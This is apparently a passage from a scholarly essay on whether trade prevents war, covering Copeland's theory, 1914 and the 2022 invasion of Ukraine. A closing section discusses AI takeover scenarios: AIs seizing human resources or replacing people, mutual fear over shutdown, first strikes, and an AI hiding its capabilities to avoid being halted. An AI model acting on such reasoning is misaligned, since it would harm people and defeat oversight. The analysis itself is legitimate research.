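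The 2001 test has a flaw, because the pair with falling trade also traded three times as much over the seven years as the pair with rising trade. In this model past trade lowers the risk for years afterwards, so the higher past trade could hide a harmful effect of the decline. To check, we can use the sum of the model's trade coefficients to estimate the risk for pairs with the same average trade but no trend. The pair with rising trade averaged 0.625 per cent of GDP and had a risk of 0.61 per cent, compared with about 0.71 per cent for steady trade at that average. The pair with falling trade averaged 1.875 per cent of GDP and had a risk of 0.55 per cent, compared with about 0.48 per cent for steady trade at that average. So for a given average, rising trade goes with less risk than steady trade, and falling trade with more, as Copeland would expect. But the result depends on whether we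 hold constant the latest year's trade or the seven-year average, so the test is weak evidence either way.

Past trends in trade are also a poor measure of leaders' expectations about future trade, which are central to Copeland's theory. The theory matters most when leaders expect a break with the trend, as he says German leaders did in 1914, when trade was still high.

A trade agreement is a more direct sign of what governments expect, because it contains promises about future policy. In 2000 Edward Mansfield and Jon Pevehouse found that trade was associated with fewer disputes mainly between countries that belonged to the same preferential trade agreement. This fits Copeland's theory, since members have more reason to believe their trade will last. But governments tend to sign such agreements with countries they already get on with, and the agreements give them a place to settle quarrels.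 Copeland doubts that trade institutions explain much about great powers, because the Soviet Union and China were outside the main postwar trade agreement during most of their confrontations with the United States.

Copeland reads several other findings as indirect support for his theory. McDonald's work links high tariffs to conflict, and a country facing high tariffs may well expect its trade to suffer, as Japan could have done after the American tariff increase of 1930. Governments in Mousseau's contract-based economies may be better able to convince others that they will keep trading. But McDonald and Mousseau explain these results differently, and the regressions do not favour Copeland's explanation over theirs. Shea similarly complains that none of the statistical models in the book measures expected trade.

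Morelli and Sonno suggest measuring conditions that would give a country reason to fear the future. They begin with a new measure of how much two countries depend on each other:

bilateral dependence = imports from each other / total imports of both

If each country imports 20 from the other and 280 from elsewhere, the measure is 40/600, or 6.7 per cent. Morelli and Sonno used it in Martin, Mayer and Thoenig's model for 1950 to 2000, replacing the separate measures of bilateral and multilateral openness. Neighbours that depended more on each other had significantly fewer disputes. In the full model, this effect shrinks with distance and disappears at around 1,300 km.

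This measure is close to Barbieri's trade share, and Morelli and Sonno calculated it from trade data that Barbieri helped compile, but they got the opposite result. One reason may be that they looked at neighbours separately and controlled for distance in the full sample. The measure also falls when two countries trade more with everyone else, so part of the result may come from multilateral openness, which had the stronger of the two effects in the original study.

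They then added oil to the analysis. If only one of two neighbours has oil, and the oil is close to the border, the other has reason to want it and the owner has reason to be afraid. The yearly chance that a dispute would involve force was 7.6 percentage points higher in such pairs, while greater bilateral dependence lowered it.

Finally, Morelli and Sonno divided the pairs for which they had supply-chain data, which start in 1990, by how unequally the two countries relied on foreign parts and materials for their exports. The effects were:

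| Reliance on foreign inputs | Effect of oil on one side of the border | Effect of bilateral dependence |
|---|---|---|
| Similar | +6.4 points (not significant) | Fewer disputes (significant) |
| Very unequal | +26.6 points (significant) | Fewer disputes (not significant) |

Morelli and Sonno conclude that trade does less for peace where countries have more reason to fear each other, which supports Copeland's general idea. The evidence is stronger for oil than for trade. Chance is unlikely to explain the difference between the two oil estimates, but going by the margins of error, it could explain the difference between the two estimates for bilateral dependence. Morelli and Sonno call this analysis preliminary. Oil fields also stay where they are, while expectations can change within months, so the test can show which pairs of countries have a lasting reason for fear, but not when a government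 loses hope of future trade.

### American foreign policy since independence

Copeland has since applied the theory to a single country over a much longer period. *A world safe for commerce* (Copeland, 2024) covers about 250 years of American foreign policy, from the Revolution to the rise of China, according to Air University Press' review, *A World Safe for Commerce*. The theory, which Copeland now calls dynamic realism, predicts softer policies when a state has strong expectations of future trade and thinks the trade will add to its long-term economic power, according to City Journal's *How Commerce Drives Foreign Policy*.

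According to a review from the Independent Institute, Copeland explains American expansion up to 1848 mainly by fear that Britain would gain control of Texas, California and Oregon, and treats belief in a national destiny and the interests of slaveholders as secondary. He connects the war with Spain in 1898 to the European powers' colonisation of Africa and China, which made American leaders less confident about future trade.

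Following one country through both peace and war partly addresses the objection about missing peaceful periods. One peaceful case is the purchase of New Orleans. Thomas Jefferson feared that France would use the port to cut off trade on the Mississippi, the kind of fear that leads to war in Copeland's theory. But Jefferson offered to buy the city, and France sold it with the rest of Louisiana in 1803. Once the United States owned the port, it no longer had to rely on a French promise to keep it open.

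## Wars between trading partners in 1914 and 2022

Critics of the idea that trade prevents war often point to two wars. In 1914 Europe's largest economies fought each other after four decades of growing trade. In 2022 Russia invaded Ukraine, although its best customers were in the European Union and Western governments had threatened severe economic sanctions.

### How much the enemies of 1914 traded

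In 1913 Russia did almost half of its trade with Germany. Gartzke and Lupu (2012), in *Trading on Preconceptions*, give these trade shares for the main powers:

| Pair | Share of first country's trade | Share of second country's trade | Enemies in 1914? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany and Russia | 13.5% | 45.5% | Yes |
| Britain and Germany | 10.0% | 11.8% | Yes |
| France and Germany | 11.7% | 7.0% | Yes |
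| Austria-Hungary and Russia | 4.2% | 3.5% | Yes |
| Germany and Austria-Hungary | 9.3% | 37.0% | No |

Total trade was about 38 per cent of national product in Germany, 52 per cent in Britain and 54 per cent in France. Trade between Britain and Germany was therefore worth roughly 5.2 per cent of Britain's national product and 4.5 per cent of Germany's. Trade between France and Germany was worth roughly 6.3 per cent of France's and 2.6 per cent of Germany's.

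Oneal and Russett have argued that trade before 1914, though high for its time, was not deep enough to prevent a major war. This is hard to reconcile with their distributed-lag test, in which trade worth 1.25 per cent of GDP counts as high dependence. Germany's trade with Britain and with France was well above that level.

### Angell's argument about profit

Angell argued that war, though still possible, was futile because the victor did not profit. He wrote that no individual German gained any Alsatian property when Germany annexed Alsace in 1871. Belgian 3 per cent government bonds sold for 96 and German ones for only 82, so a large army did not seem to improve a country's credit. Angell thought governments would keep preparing for war until public opinion changed. In a 1933 edition, he argued that the First World War had confirmed his thesis.

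But he did not always keep to it. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* quotes him as saying in 1914 that "there will never be another war between European powers". The bond prices also look less reassuring in hindsight, since Germany invaded Belgium that August.

### A war that began in the Balkans

Gartzke and Lupu argue that trade did not really fail to prevent war in 1914, because the war began between countries that traded little with one another. They divide Europe into two groups. Britain, France and Germany had close trade and financial ties, and Russia depended heavily on all three. Austria-Hungary, the Ottoman Empire and the Balkan states had much weaker ties with one another.

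From 1871 to 1913, the powers that were well connected by trade had several dangerous quarrels and settled them all without war. Britain gave way to France over Siam in 1893, and France gave way to Britain at Fashoda in 1898. In 1904 the Russian navy fired on British fishing boats in the North Sea, mistaking them for Japanese warships, and Britain did not retaliate even though it was Japan's ally. Germany backed down over Morocco after the crisis of 1905 and again in 1911. Disputes in the Balkans, however, led to wars in the 1870s and in 1885, 1897, 1912 and 1913.

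Austria-Hungary and Serbia had already lost most of their trade with each other by the time they went to war in 1914, so neither had much left to protect. Serbia had started buying more from France and had formed a customs union with Bulgaria. Austria-Hungary responded in 1906 by refusing to import Serbian livestock, and Serbia found other buyers.

But a war between Austria-Hungary and Serbia would have been another Balkan war if Germany and Russia, which traded a great deal with each other, had stayed out. Gartzke and Lupu blame the alliances. During the Balkan war of 1912, Russia told France that it would not fight even if Austria-Hungary attacked Serbia, and Germany declined to support Austria-Hungary's ambitions. Each retreat made the next one more damaging to a government's reputation, so Germany and Russia gave their allies firmer promises. By 1914 they were in a game of Chicken, in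 which two drivers race towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve. The German foreign minister, Gottlieb von Jagow, thought that the more energetically Germany supported Austria-Hungary, the quieter Russia would stay. Russian officials thought that Germany would relent if Russia stood firm.

Gartzke and Lupu think trade helped keep the peace for forty years, but they also think it made each side more confident that the other would give in, because everyone knew how much there was to lose in a war. This resembles Morrow's argument that a country with more to lose attracts more threats. So even on Gartzke and Lupu's account, trade may have contributed to the miscalculation of 1914.

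The comparison between the two groups also has weaknesses. The western powers quarrelled mainly over colonies, which they could divide or exchange, while the Balkan states fought over neighbouring land as the Ottoman Empire fell apart. Russia is counted in the peaceful group when it avoids war with Britain and in the warlike group when it fights Turkey. Gartzke and Lupu concede that they cannot trace each peaceful outcome to leaders' concern about trade. Their best evidence is the crisis of 1911, when the withdrawal of French loans led German financiers to call for calm.

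They see the same pattern among countries that could have joined the war later. Denmark, the Netherlands, Norway and Sweden traded heavily and stayed neutral, while Bulgaria, Greece, Portugal, Romania and Turkey traded less and fought. Denmark stayed neutral even though it had an unresolved territorial dispute with Germany. But a small country on Germany's border had good reasons to stay neutral however much it traded, and Spain stayed out although it traded little.

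### German fears about future trade

Copeland focuses on Germany's decision to go to war. Trade was high in 1913 and 1914, but it had been high for thirty years, so its level cannot explain the timing of the war. Copeland argues that German leaders expected their trade to decline and attacked to secure long-term access to markets and raw materials.

Some independent evidence supports this. McDonald and Kevin Sweeney found that tariffs between Germany and Russia were rising before the war, and that from 1865 to 1914 countries with lower trade barriers were less prone to conflict. Gartzke and Lupu are wary of using tariffs as evidence, because the hostility that leads to war can also lead governments to raise tariffs.

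The two accounts conflict most directly over what German leaders wanted. According to Gartzke and Lupu, German leaders wanted Russia to back down, and once Russia had mobilised, they chose to fight at once because delay would have given France and Russia time to prepare. Gartzke and Lupu also point out that governments usually start preventive wars when their country is in decline, and Germany was rising. Copeland thinks that German leaders went to war deliberately because they feared for their country's economic future.

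*The New History of World War I* (Lieber 2007) is closer to Copeland on German leaders' intent. It concludes from newer evidence that they saw an opportunity to start a war they wanted, and had not lost control of events. This does not show that they wanted war because of trade. Germany's rise is still consistent with Copeland's argument, since a growing economy may depend on imports that its rivals could cut off.

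The timing is a problem for Copeland's argument that fear of losing trade led Germany to war. Germany refused to back Austria-Hungary fully in 1912 and 1913, then gave it unconditional support in July 1914. If that fear drove the change, German leaders must have become much more pessimistic about trade within about a year. The growing damage Germany would suffer from backing down explains the change more easily, though a government that already feared for its markets might have been readier to risk war.

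The disagreement also matters for policy. Gartzke and Lupu suggest that Europe might have avoided the war if Eastern Europe had been as integrated as the West. On Copeland's theory, more trade would have helped only if German leaders had expected it to last.

### Russia's trade before the invasion of Ukraine

By 2022 Russia and Ukraine were no longer close trading partners. According to TransResearch Consortium's *The Russo-Ukrainian War*, Russia and its allies accounted for 64 per cent of Ukraine's total trade in 1998 but only about 7 per cent in 2020. If we count only Ukraine's trade with this group and Western Europe, the group's share was around 60 per cent from 1999 to 2012, less than half by 2014 and under 30 per cent by 2020.

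Some of the fall in trade came after Russia annexed Crimea in 2014 and backed a war in eastern Ukraine. Earlier fighting had therefore reduced the trade that might have discouraged the 2022 invasion, much as the livestock dispute had reduced trade between Austria-Hungary and Serbia.

Trade between Russia and Ukraine therefore does not make the invasion a clear exception to the commercial peace. It is harder to explain why Russia risked its trade with the European Union, its largest trading partner. The EU accounted for more than a third of Russia's trade in goods and bought most of its pipeline gas exports.

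### Europe's dependence on Russian energy

Vladimir Putin may have expected Europe to do little about the invasion of Ukraine because it needed Russian energy. Kulakevich argues in *The War in Ukraine* that Putin knew the invasion could be costly but expected Western governments to be reluctant to disrupt established economic ties.

In February 2026, the economists Damien Besancenot and Radu Vranceanu published a formal model of this kind of bet, which ESSEC's *Economic Decoupling and National Interest* summarises. Two powers with closely linked economies dispute a territory, and the attacker hopes that the defender will accept a bad compromise rather than lose its trade. Suppose the territory is worth 10 to the defender, which would lose 6 from fighting and 8 from the end of trade. Its total losses would be 14, more than the territory is worth, so it gives in. If it had cut the trade to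 3 beforehand, it would lose only 9 by resisting, and the attacker would have to expect a fight.

In the example, the defender gives up trade worth 5 in peacetime to make its resistance credible. Besancenot and Vranceanu find that this works only when the two economies are moderately integrated. If they trade very little, they lose little by fighting, so war is likely. If they trade a great deal, the defender would lose too much by cutting enough trade to make its resistance credible. When the attacker also does not know how much the defender values the territory, cutting trade can signal resolve, but a less determined defender may do the same, so war remains possible.

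Mayer, Méjean and Thoenig concluded that decoupling makes war more likely, because in their model the risk depends on the two sides' combined cost of fighting. Besancenot and Vranceanu instead stress the defender's cost of fighting, which an attacker can exploit. Their model fits 2022 only loosely, because Russia attacked Ukraine, while the countries that depended on Russian energy were Ukraine's supporters.

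If Putin expected Europe to respond cautiously, he was wrong. The European Union imposed heavy sanctions and sharply reduced its purchases of Russian gas. Fearon counts mistakes about how an opponent will respond among the main reasons governments fail to settle. Trade does little to deter an invader who does not expect to lose that trade.

### A ruler who does not bear the loss

Another explanation is that Putin could ignore the economic damage of the invasion. Ito argues that trade is only weakly linked to peace under authoritarian governments because their rulers need not fear voters. Leaving out trade in oil and natural gas made little difference to Ito's results, so fuel exports do not seem to explain the weak link.

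But the data end in 2014, and Ito counts Russia as a hybrid regime, so the regressions are only indirect evidence about the invasion. Ito also calls Putin's decision irrational, which is a different explanation, since a ruler who can shift the losses from a war onto other people may start one rationally.

This account also partly conflicts with Kulakevich's. If Putin did not care about losing trade, the prospect of weak sanctions would have mattered much less to him, though he might still have hoped that Europe's dependence on Russian energy would limit its military aid to Ukraine.

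### Other buyers for Russian exports

Russia could also hope to replace its European customers. After the invasion, India and China bought much more Russian oil, which tankers could carry to new ports. Gas was harder to redirect because the main pipelines ran to Europe. The new buyers reduced Russia's losses, but we cannot infer from their purchases how much the Russian government had counted on them before the invasion.

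In Martin, Mayer and Thoenig's theory, neighbours are most likely to fight when they trade little with each other and a lot with everyone else. Russia and Ukraine had moved in that direction by 2020. But the theory assumes that war leaves trade with outsiders mostly intact, and Europe, Russia's largest outside partner, was threatening sanctions. The theory is therefore better at explaining why Russia had little trade to lose with Ukraine than why it risked its trade with Europe.

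### Fear of losing Ukraine

Russia may also have fought because it expected to lose Ukraine as a trading partner, which would fit Copeland's theory. According to The Strategist's *How the West paved the way for Russia's invasion of Ukraine*, the European Union made clear that Ukraine could not both sign an association agreement with it and join Russia's Eurasian Economic Union. The Swedish Institute of International Affairs' *How Russia's War Is Undermining World Order* disputes that this threatened Russia, arguing that the 2014 association agreement did not challenge Russia and Ukraine's existing free trade agreement.

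A country can have free trade agreements with two partners at once, but the members of a customs union such as Russia's set their tariffs together. Ukraine could therefore keep its existing arrangement with Russia while trading freely with the European Union, but it could not also join the closer union that Russia wanted.

Fear of lost trade explains Russia's actions in 2014 better than its full invasion in 2022, when it had little trade with Ukraine left to lose. Russia had caused part of the decline in trade itself, as Japan had before 1941. In 2022, Russian leaders may still have feared losing Ukraine as an ally or a buffer, but that fear would not have been about trade.

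### How much one war can show

The commercial peace is a claim about probabilities, so a war between trading partners does not refute it. Suppose two great powers have a 1 per cent chance of war each year, and heavy trade either lowers it to 0.7 per cent, in line with the CSIS estimate for a doubling of trade, or has no effect. If we start by thinking these equally likely, one war between heavy traders should reduce our estimate of the chance that trade lowers the risk from 50 per cent to 41 per cent (0.7/1.7).

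One war is much stronger evidence against a bolder claim. If a claim said trade lowers the yearly risk of war from 1 per cent to 0.01 per cent, one war would, by the same calculation, cut the probability that the claim is true from 50 per cent to about 1 per cent. The war in 1914 is therefore strong evidence against Angell's prediction that Europe would never have another war, but only weak evidence against the claim that trade makes war somewhat less likely.

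Gartzke and Lupu object that critics who start from the war leave out the peaceful years, which are also evidence. Britain, France, Germany and Russia form six pairs, and no pair went to war with each other from 1872 to 1913, which makes 252 peaceful dyad-years. Using the figures above, the chance of a peace that long is about 17 per cent if trade makes war less likely and 8 per cent if it does not. The peace therefore roughly doubles the odds that trade makes war less likely.

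In 1914 Germany went to war with the other three. If we count this as one war, it multiplies the odds by 0.7, and the whole period still favours the commercial peace. If we count three wars, they multiply the odds by 0.7³, or 0.34, and the whole period counts against the commercial peace. Counting one war is more accurate because alliances connected the three conflicts, but those connections also mean that the 252 peaceful years are not independent evidence.

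Studying a single case can help show how trade entered into a decision. Historians can trace the effects of the livestock dispute of 1906 or the French withdrawal of loans in 1911, but a regression on yearly trade figures would probably miss both.

Cases of peace need the same caution. Ito notes that France and Germany placed their coal and steel industries under a common authority after the Second World War, and that war between them has become unimaginable. But both were also democracies and American allies facing the Soviet Union, and either democracy or the alliance could have kept the peace without trade.

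## Arguments about whether trade would restrain a powerful AI

Economists, philosophers and AI researchers disagree about whether trade would discourage war between people and a powerful AI. They use "powerful AI" to mean an AI system, or a group of them, that can pursue its own aims and could fight states or humanity with a real chance of winning. The question matters most if the AI is misaligned, meaning that its aims conflict with what people want, because an AI that cared about people would not need a commercial reason to leave them alone. Nobody has data on such a conflict, so both sides argue from models and analogies.

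### Comparative advantage

The optimistic case usually starts from comparative advantage, the principle that two parties can gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything. The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong illustrates this in *Comparative and absolute advantage in AI*. In his example, a person needs 10,000 joules to make either a hamburger or a cat video, while an AI needs 5 joules for a hamburger and 20 for a video.

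With the energy each uses to make a video, the person could make one hamburger and the AI could make four. Both therefore gain if the person makes videos and trades each one to the AI for between one and four hamburgers. If they exchange one video for two hamburgers, the person gets two hamburgers for 10,000 joules instead of 20,000, and the AI gets a video for 10 joules instead of 20.

Armstrong argues that the AI would gain far more by taking the person's energy than by trading. The AI could make 500 videos with the 10,000 joules that the person spends on one. Armstrong calculates that if the person could make a hundred videos a day and the world lasted only one day, the AI would try to seize the energy even with a one in 50,000 chance of success.

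That threshold is too low, because an attack would presumably end the trade. Buying a hundred videos saves the AI 1,000 joules, enough for 50 more videos, while seizing the energy would give it enough for 50,000. The AI should therefore attack only if its chance of success is above one in a thousand.

The threshold rises much further if the AI has something of its own to lose. Suppose it starts with as much energy as the person, and people would destroy it after a failed attack. Without trade, it should attack if its chance of success is above 50 per cent. With trade, the figure is 50.05 per cent, so nearly all the restraint in this example comes from the danger of losing.

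One reader replied that the example leaves out a better trade, in which the AI buys the energy itself. The AI uses 10 joules to make two hamburgers. A person who would need 20,000 joules to make them should be glad to trade 10,000 joules for them. The AI would then gain 9,990 joules, so buying would be better than seizing the 10,000 joules if fighting used more than 10. This works as long as people accept a low price and have more to sell. But people can sell a mine or land only once, and afterwards they may have only their labour to offer.

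### Powerful states and weak ones

The economist Garett Jones has pointed out that very unequal powers already coexist. The powerful mostly trade with the weak instead of destroying them and taking what they have, so a large difference in power does not by itself lead to war.

Critics reply that most of a country's value to a conqueror today comes from its people. Most income from production goes to workers, and a war kills or drives away the people whose skills produce it. The United States could probably conquer Mexico, but it would struggle to control the population, would lose a trading partner and would gain little from the land and minerals. If AI systems could do all the work, a conqueror could get rid of the population, keep the land and run the factories with copies of its own AI. Human skills would then be cheap and natural resources expensive, and resources are easier to steal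 than skills. The argument applies to a government that has such AI systems as well as to an AI acting for itself.

Armstrong adds that countries are rarely better than their neighbours at everything, dislike risk, seldom plan far ahead and have to persuade their own people to fight. An AI might also dislike risk, but it would not need to win over voters. Colonial history also weakens Jones's observation. Europeans in North America traded widely with Native Americans for furs and deerskins, but still took most of their land.

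Another common objection is that people do not trade with ants. One defender of trade answers that this is because people cannot communicate with ants, not because ants are weak. If people could offer mosquitoes stored cattle blood in return for never biting anyone, this would probably be cheaper than exterminating them. This is a fair correction, since a stronger party has no reason to destroy a weaker one if a bargain costs less. But the cost of a bargain recurs every year, while extermination is paid for once. If the bargain costs 1 unit a year and the stronger party discounts the future by 1 per cent a year, the present value of the total cost is about 100 units, so the stronger party would do better to exterminate the weaker one if that cost less than 100. For a bargain to last, the weaker party usually has to provide something worth more than its upkeep.

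### An AI that takes only part of what people produce

The most detailed economic case for restraint is Thompson's *Some economics of artificial super intelligence* (2025). The AI in its model gives no weight to human welfare and wants zinc, which people produce, to make paperclips. The AI buys the zinc if governments can punish theft and punishing it would cost them less than the theft. Thompson then assumes the AI is too strong to punish and considers three settings.

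In the first, several equally strong AIs each control an area, and people can move between them. If the local AI ever takes everything, people move some of their production to a rival that takes less, and never come back. Suppose that taking everything brings the AI 100 this year and 10 in every later year, while taking only part brings 40 every year. If d is the value today of 1 received next year, the AI does at least as well by taking part when

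40 / (1 − d) ≥ 100 + 10d / (1 − d)

This is true when d is at least 0.67, so the AI holds back if it values next year's zinc at least two-thirds as much as this year's.

In the second setting there is only one AI, and people have nowhere to go. Thompson uses the economist Mancur Olson's idea that a secure ruler has a stake in what the subjects produce. People who lose everything this year have little reason to produce much next year, so, as in the first setting, the AI taxes them instead of taking everything if it is patient enough. Thompson expects it to be patient, because software has no natural lifespan. It might also promise to limit its taxes so that people would produce more. Thompson accepts that the same reasoning applies to slavery. A patient AI that owned people would give them food, education and healthcare to the extent that this raised their output.

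In the third setting the AI has only one chance to deal with people and no stake in what they produce later. People respond by producing just enough to live on, which leaves almost nothing to steal. If the AI wants more zinc, it has to pay people before they make it. Thompson takes this idea from Peter Leeson's study of how traders dealt with bandits in precolonial west central Africa.

| Setting | If the AI is patient | If the AI is impatient |
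|---|---|---|
| Rival AIs | People stay and lose part of their output | People lose everything once, then lose part of their output to a rival |
| One AI with a lasting stake | People pay a tax and keep the rest | People lose everything, then produce less and lose that too |
| An AI with no lasting stake | People receive full payment in advance | The AI ignores people, who live at subsistence |

Thompson says people do worse in each successive setting, but the model's payoffs do not support this. People get nothing in return for a tax, while an AI that buys on credit pays them in full. Trade occurs only in the third setting. In the other two, the AI avoids ruining people so that it can keep stealing from them.

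The third setting assumes that the AI cannot force people to work. If it could threaten anyone who produced too little, people would gain nothing by deliberately producing less.

A more general problem is that the AI in this model never has the option of replacing people. Suppose it could pay 200 once to put machines on the same land and get 60 a year, instead of 40 in taxes. The extra 20 a year is worth more than 200 if d is above 0.9. An AI with d between 0.67 and 0.9 would tax people, and a more patient one would replace them. If AI systems are as patient as Thompson expects, this could be bad for people.

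### Rights to make contracts and own property

The legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein think that the law could make trade with AI a reason for peace. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, propose that AI systems should be able to make contracts, own property and sue for damage. At present a company owns its AI systems and can shut down or retrain any whose goals it dislikes. A misaligned system therefore has reason to resist, and people who expect resistance have reason to act first. Salib and Goldstein model this as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by attacking whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither attacked:

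| | AI attacks | AI leaves people alone |
|---|---|---|
| People attack | 1,000 each | People 5,000, AI 0 |
| People leave the AI alone | People 0, AI 5,000 | 3,000 each |

A contract not to fight would not help, because after a successful attack there might be no court left to enforce it. But courts can enforce small contracts, such as one in which people give an AI computing time and it designs a vaccine. Suppose each exchange is worth 3 to each side, and a successful surprise attack is worth 5,000 to the attacker. After 1,667 exchanges, each side has gained more from trade than it could get from such an attack.

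This calculation ignores discounting. Salib and Goldstein say that discounting would generally just increase the number of exchanges needed, but it can mean that no number is enough. An endless series of exchanges worth 3 each has a present value of 3/(1 − d), where d is now the discount factor from one exchange to the next. This exceeds 5,000 only if d is above 0.9994. If the two sides trade once a day, each must value a gain next year at least about 80 per cent as much as the same gain this year. If they trade once a year, the figure is 99.94 per cent. The argument is therefore much stronger when trade is frequent or very valuable.

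Even then, peace is not guaranteed, because a side that expects an attack still does better by attacking. If peaceful trade is worth 6,000 to each side, a side should choose it only if it thinks the other is at least 50 per cent likely to do the same. If trade is worth 10,000, about 17 per cent is enough. Salib and Goldstein recognise this problem and think granting rights would help by showing the AI that people intend to cooperate.

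They support their argument with studies of trade between countries, although that evidence is more mixed than they suggest. They also cite a finding that Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious conflict today. In a randomised experiment, Israelis who could trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. The experiment avoids reverse causation, but it shows how financial interests affect human voters, and an AI might respond differently.

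Salib and Goldstein oppose giving AI systems rights to reproduce, to improve themselves or to keep their activities private. They think these rights would make conflict more likely, because people could face a sudden or hidden increase in AI power. They would also withdraw an AI's property and contract rights if it used its wealth to become more dangerous. An AI might still use its property and contract rights to grow so strong that it no longer needed peace. They accept this risk because in their model conflict is almost certain without those rights. If people could control such an AI in some other way, the risk would be harder to justify.

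### When human work no longer pays for itself

Salib and Goldstein agree that these rights would protect people only while an AI had something to gain from them. Kaj Sotala and Roman Yampolskiy, in their survey *Responses to Catastrophic AGI Risk*, doubted that an AI would keep people around for the sake of trade, because it might get rid of them and create better trading partners. An AI could also ruin people without violating their property rights, by selling them addictive products or talking them into bad deals.

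Sotala and Yampolskiy compare people to working horses in Britain, an example from the economic historian Gregory Clark. There were 3.25 million of these horses in 1901 and fewer than two million by 1924, after engines had taken over much of their work. At a low enough wage all of them could have kept their jobs, but that wage would not have paid for their feed.

Armstrong's example has the same problem. The AI can make a video for 20 joules, so it will never give more than that for one. A person who had to buy the 10,000 joules they need to make the video would lose at least 9,980. The trade works only because the person already owns the energy. Comparative advantage means that trade offers some gain, but the gain may not be enough for a person to live on.

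Salib and Goldstein argue that whether trade would restrain a powerful AI depends on what the AI is short of, a point they take from the economics writer Noah Smith. They imagine an AI that wants to find as many prime numbers as possible. If it is short of chips, it may hire people to maintain its servers, even though it could do the work better itself, because this leaves more computing power for finding primes. It can pay them in food and energy, which it has plenty of. But if it is short of energy, it has reason to take the world's power supply and let people starve.

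They add that a very capable AI might solve an energy shortage, for instance by building fusion reactors, which would help people for a while. But chips also take energy and materials to make, so an AI that could make any number of them might soon compete with people for both. Smith accepts that if AI could turn energy into more computing power, it could benefit from letting people starve.

How much people would have to contribute is the subject of Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*. People and an AI that does not care about them divide a fixed stock of resources. Let i be the AI's independence, the fraction of its full output that it could produce without human help. It will then give up at most 1 − i of the resources to keep that help. Let n be the share that people need to live as well as they did before AI. Both sides can be better off together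 only if

n < 1 − i

The share that people need in order to keep working must also be below 1 − i.

AI can reduce n by making resources more productive in human hands. In the version Mohseni uses for calculations, a fivefold increase in productivity means people need 20 per cent of the resources to be as well off as before AI. An AI with an independence of 0.7 would give up to 30 per cent, so both could gain. At 0.9 it would give up at most 10 per cent, and people would be worse off than before AI. If their resources became twenty times as productive, they would need only 5 per cent, and both could gain. At full independence no increase is enough, because the AI loses something with every unit it leaves to people.

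This condition concerns the AI's dependence on people, not its ability, which supports Salib and Goldstein's view that people could still trade with an AI far more capable than themselves. Mohseni assumes that more capable AI will depend on people less, but notes that new kinds of human work might keep appearing.

People can also demand more if they can threaten the AI. If they could destroy 15 per cent of its full output, an AI with an independence of 0.9 might give up as much as 25 per cent of the resources, partly in exchange for human help and partly to avoid a fight. A threat of fixed size would matter less as the AI's output grew.

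Even if a good bargain is possible, people may not get it. An AI in a strong bargaining position could pay them just enough to keep them working. Groups offering the same service would also undercut one another, so most of the benefit might go to whoever controlled something the AI could not get elsewhere, such as advanced chips.

Matthew Barnett has argued that an AI that does not need people also has less reason to harm them. Mohseni agrees about an AI that can get what it wants without taking anything people have. But an AI with open-ended goals would want people's land and energy, and it could outbid them for both without starting a war.

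*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion by treating AI systems as an evolving population. Systems sometimes fail, and if people mainly restore the ones that treated humans well, good behaviour is a kind of insurance. This incentive weakens if AI systems learn to restore themselves or become too numerous for people to look after. A sufficiently independent population of AI systems could keep growing while humanity declined.

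### Why the two sides might fail to reach a deal

Even if an AI still needed people, the two sides might go to war. Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* applies the bargaining model of war to AI systems with roughly human abilities. He leaves out much stronger systems because they would have little to fear from fighting.

He expects the two sides to disagree about who would win. Tests of AI systems measure how many questions they answer correctly, which is little help in judging their chances in a war, and there has been no earlier war to learn from. Each side may also interpret the same evidence differently or try to bluff. Suppose they dispute resources worth 100, of which a war would destroy 20. People put their chance of winning at 60 per cent and expect to get 48 from a war. The AI puts its own chance at 70 per cent and expects 56. Together they need at least 104, so no division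 of the 100 satisfies both. If war would also end trade worth 5 to each of them, they would settle for 43 and 51, or 94 in total. Trade can therefore make a deal possible when the disagreement is moderate.

An AI may also hide what it can do. Mohseni shows that if people would halt any highly capable AI, even an AI that cares about them has reason to seem weaker than it is, as long as it wants to keep running and is unlikely to be caught.

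Rapid shifts in power are a harder problem. Goldstein expects AI systems to improve as developers give them more data and computing power, sometimes in sudden jumps, and thinks they may eventually improve themselves. People might then attack while they could still win, even if they lost valuable trade, because the AI could not commit to being generous once it was stronger, as in Fearon's account of shifting power. Some disputes are also about power itself, such as whether people can switch the AI off, so any compromise would change who could win a later war.

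The third difficulty is that people and AI systems share few conventions for limiting a war. Human enemies sometimes stop at a coastline or avoid using nuclear weapons because each expects the other to do the same. They may also spare each other's civilians to protect their own. An AI may have no civilians or cities, and its data centres may be inside human cities. Goldstein worries that even a limited war would therefore become total. This is more a reason to expect a war to escalate than to expect one to begin, and the prospect of total war might make both sides more cautious.

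He recommends measuring AI capabilities better, limiting how fast they grow and perhaps giving AI systems a territory of their own, such as Antarctica. He also suggests more trade, because it would give both sides more to lose.

Fear alone could also start a war. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) describes a situation in which people fear that an AI will gain power over them and the AI fears that people will shut it down. Each side might then want to strike first, even though both would prefer to cooperate. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) finds that peace can last only if the AI expects to do worse by fighting than by cooperating. Otherwise, people who understand its incentives have reason to attack first. On this view, trade can preserve peace only if it makes peace more profitable for the AI than taking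 control, and if people believe that it does.

Totschnig argued in 2025 that war could break out even between well-meaning sides if each could badly hurt the other, and that people might do best to surrender in order to establish trust. *The Possibility of Artificial Intelligence Becoming a Subject and the Alignment Problem* (2026) calls this far too pessimistic. It suggests that people should show AI systems how to cooperate and offer them things the systems cannot produce themselves. The offer would give an AI a reason to keep people around only if it wanted those things and could not take them by force.

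*Reframing AGI Confrontation with Off Earth Autonomy* (2026) proposes giving an AI a way to become independent in space, so that it would have less reason to fight for control of Earth. It would need human infrastructure to get there, which would give it a reason to cooperate at first. But people might change their minds about helping, and the AI could not easily prove that it would not attack given the chance. Once established in space, it would also need to trade with people less.

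## Which findings about states apply to a powerful AI

Trade seems to restrain a state from fighting only if fighting would stop the trade and the trading partner is hard to replace. The people who choose between peace and war must also bear the loss themselves and expect the trade to last. It also helps if each side can believe the other's threats and promises. Nobody has tested these conditions on a powerful AI, so applying them to one requires inference.

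### Whether a war would end the trade

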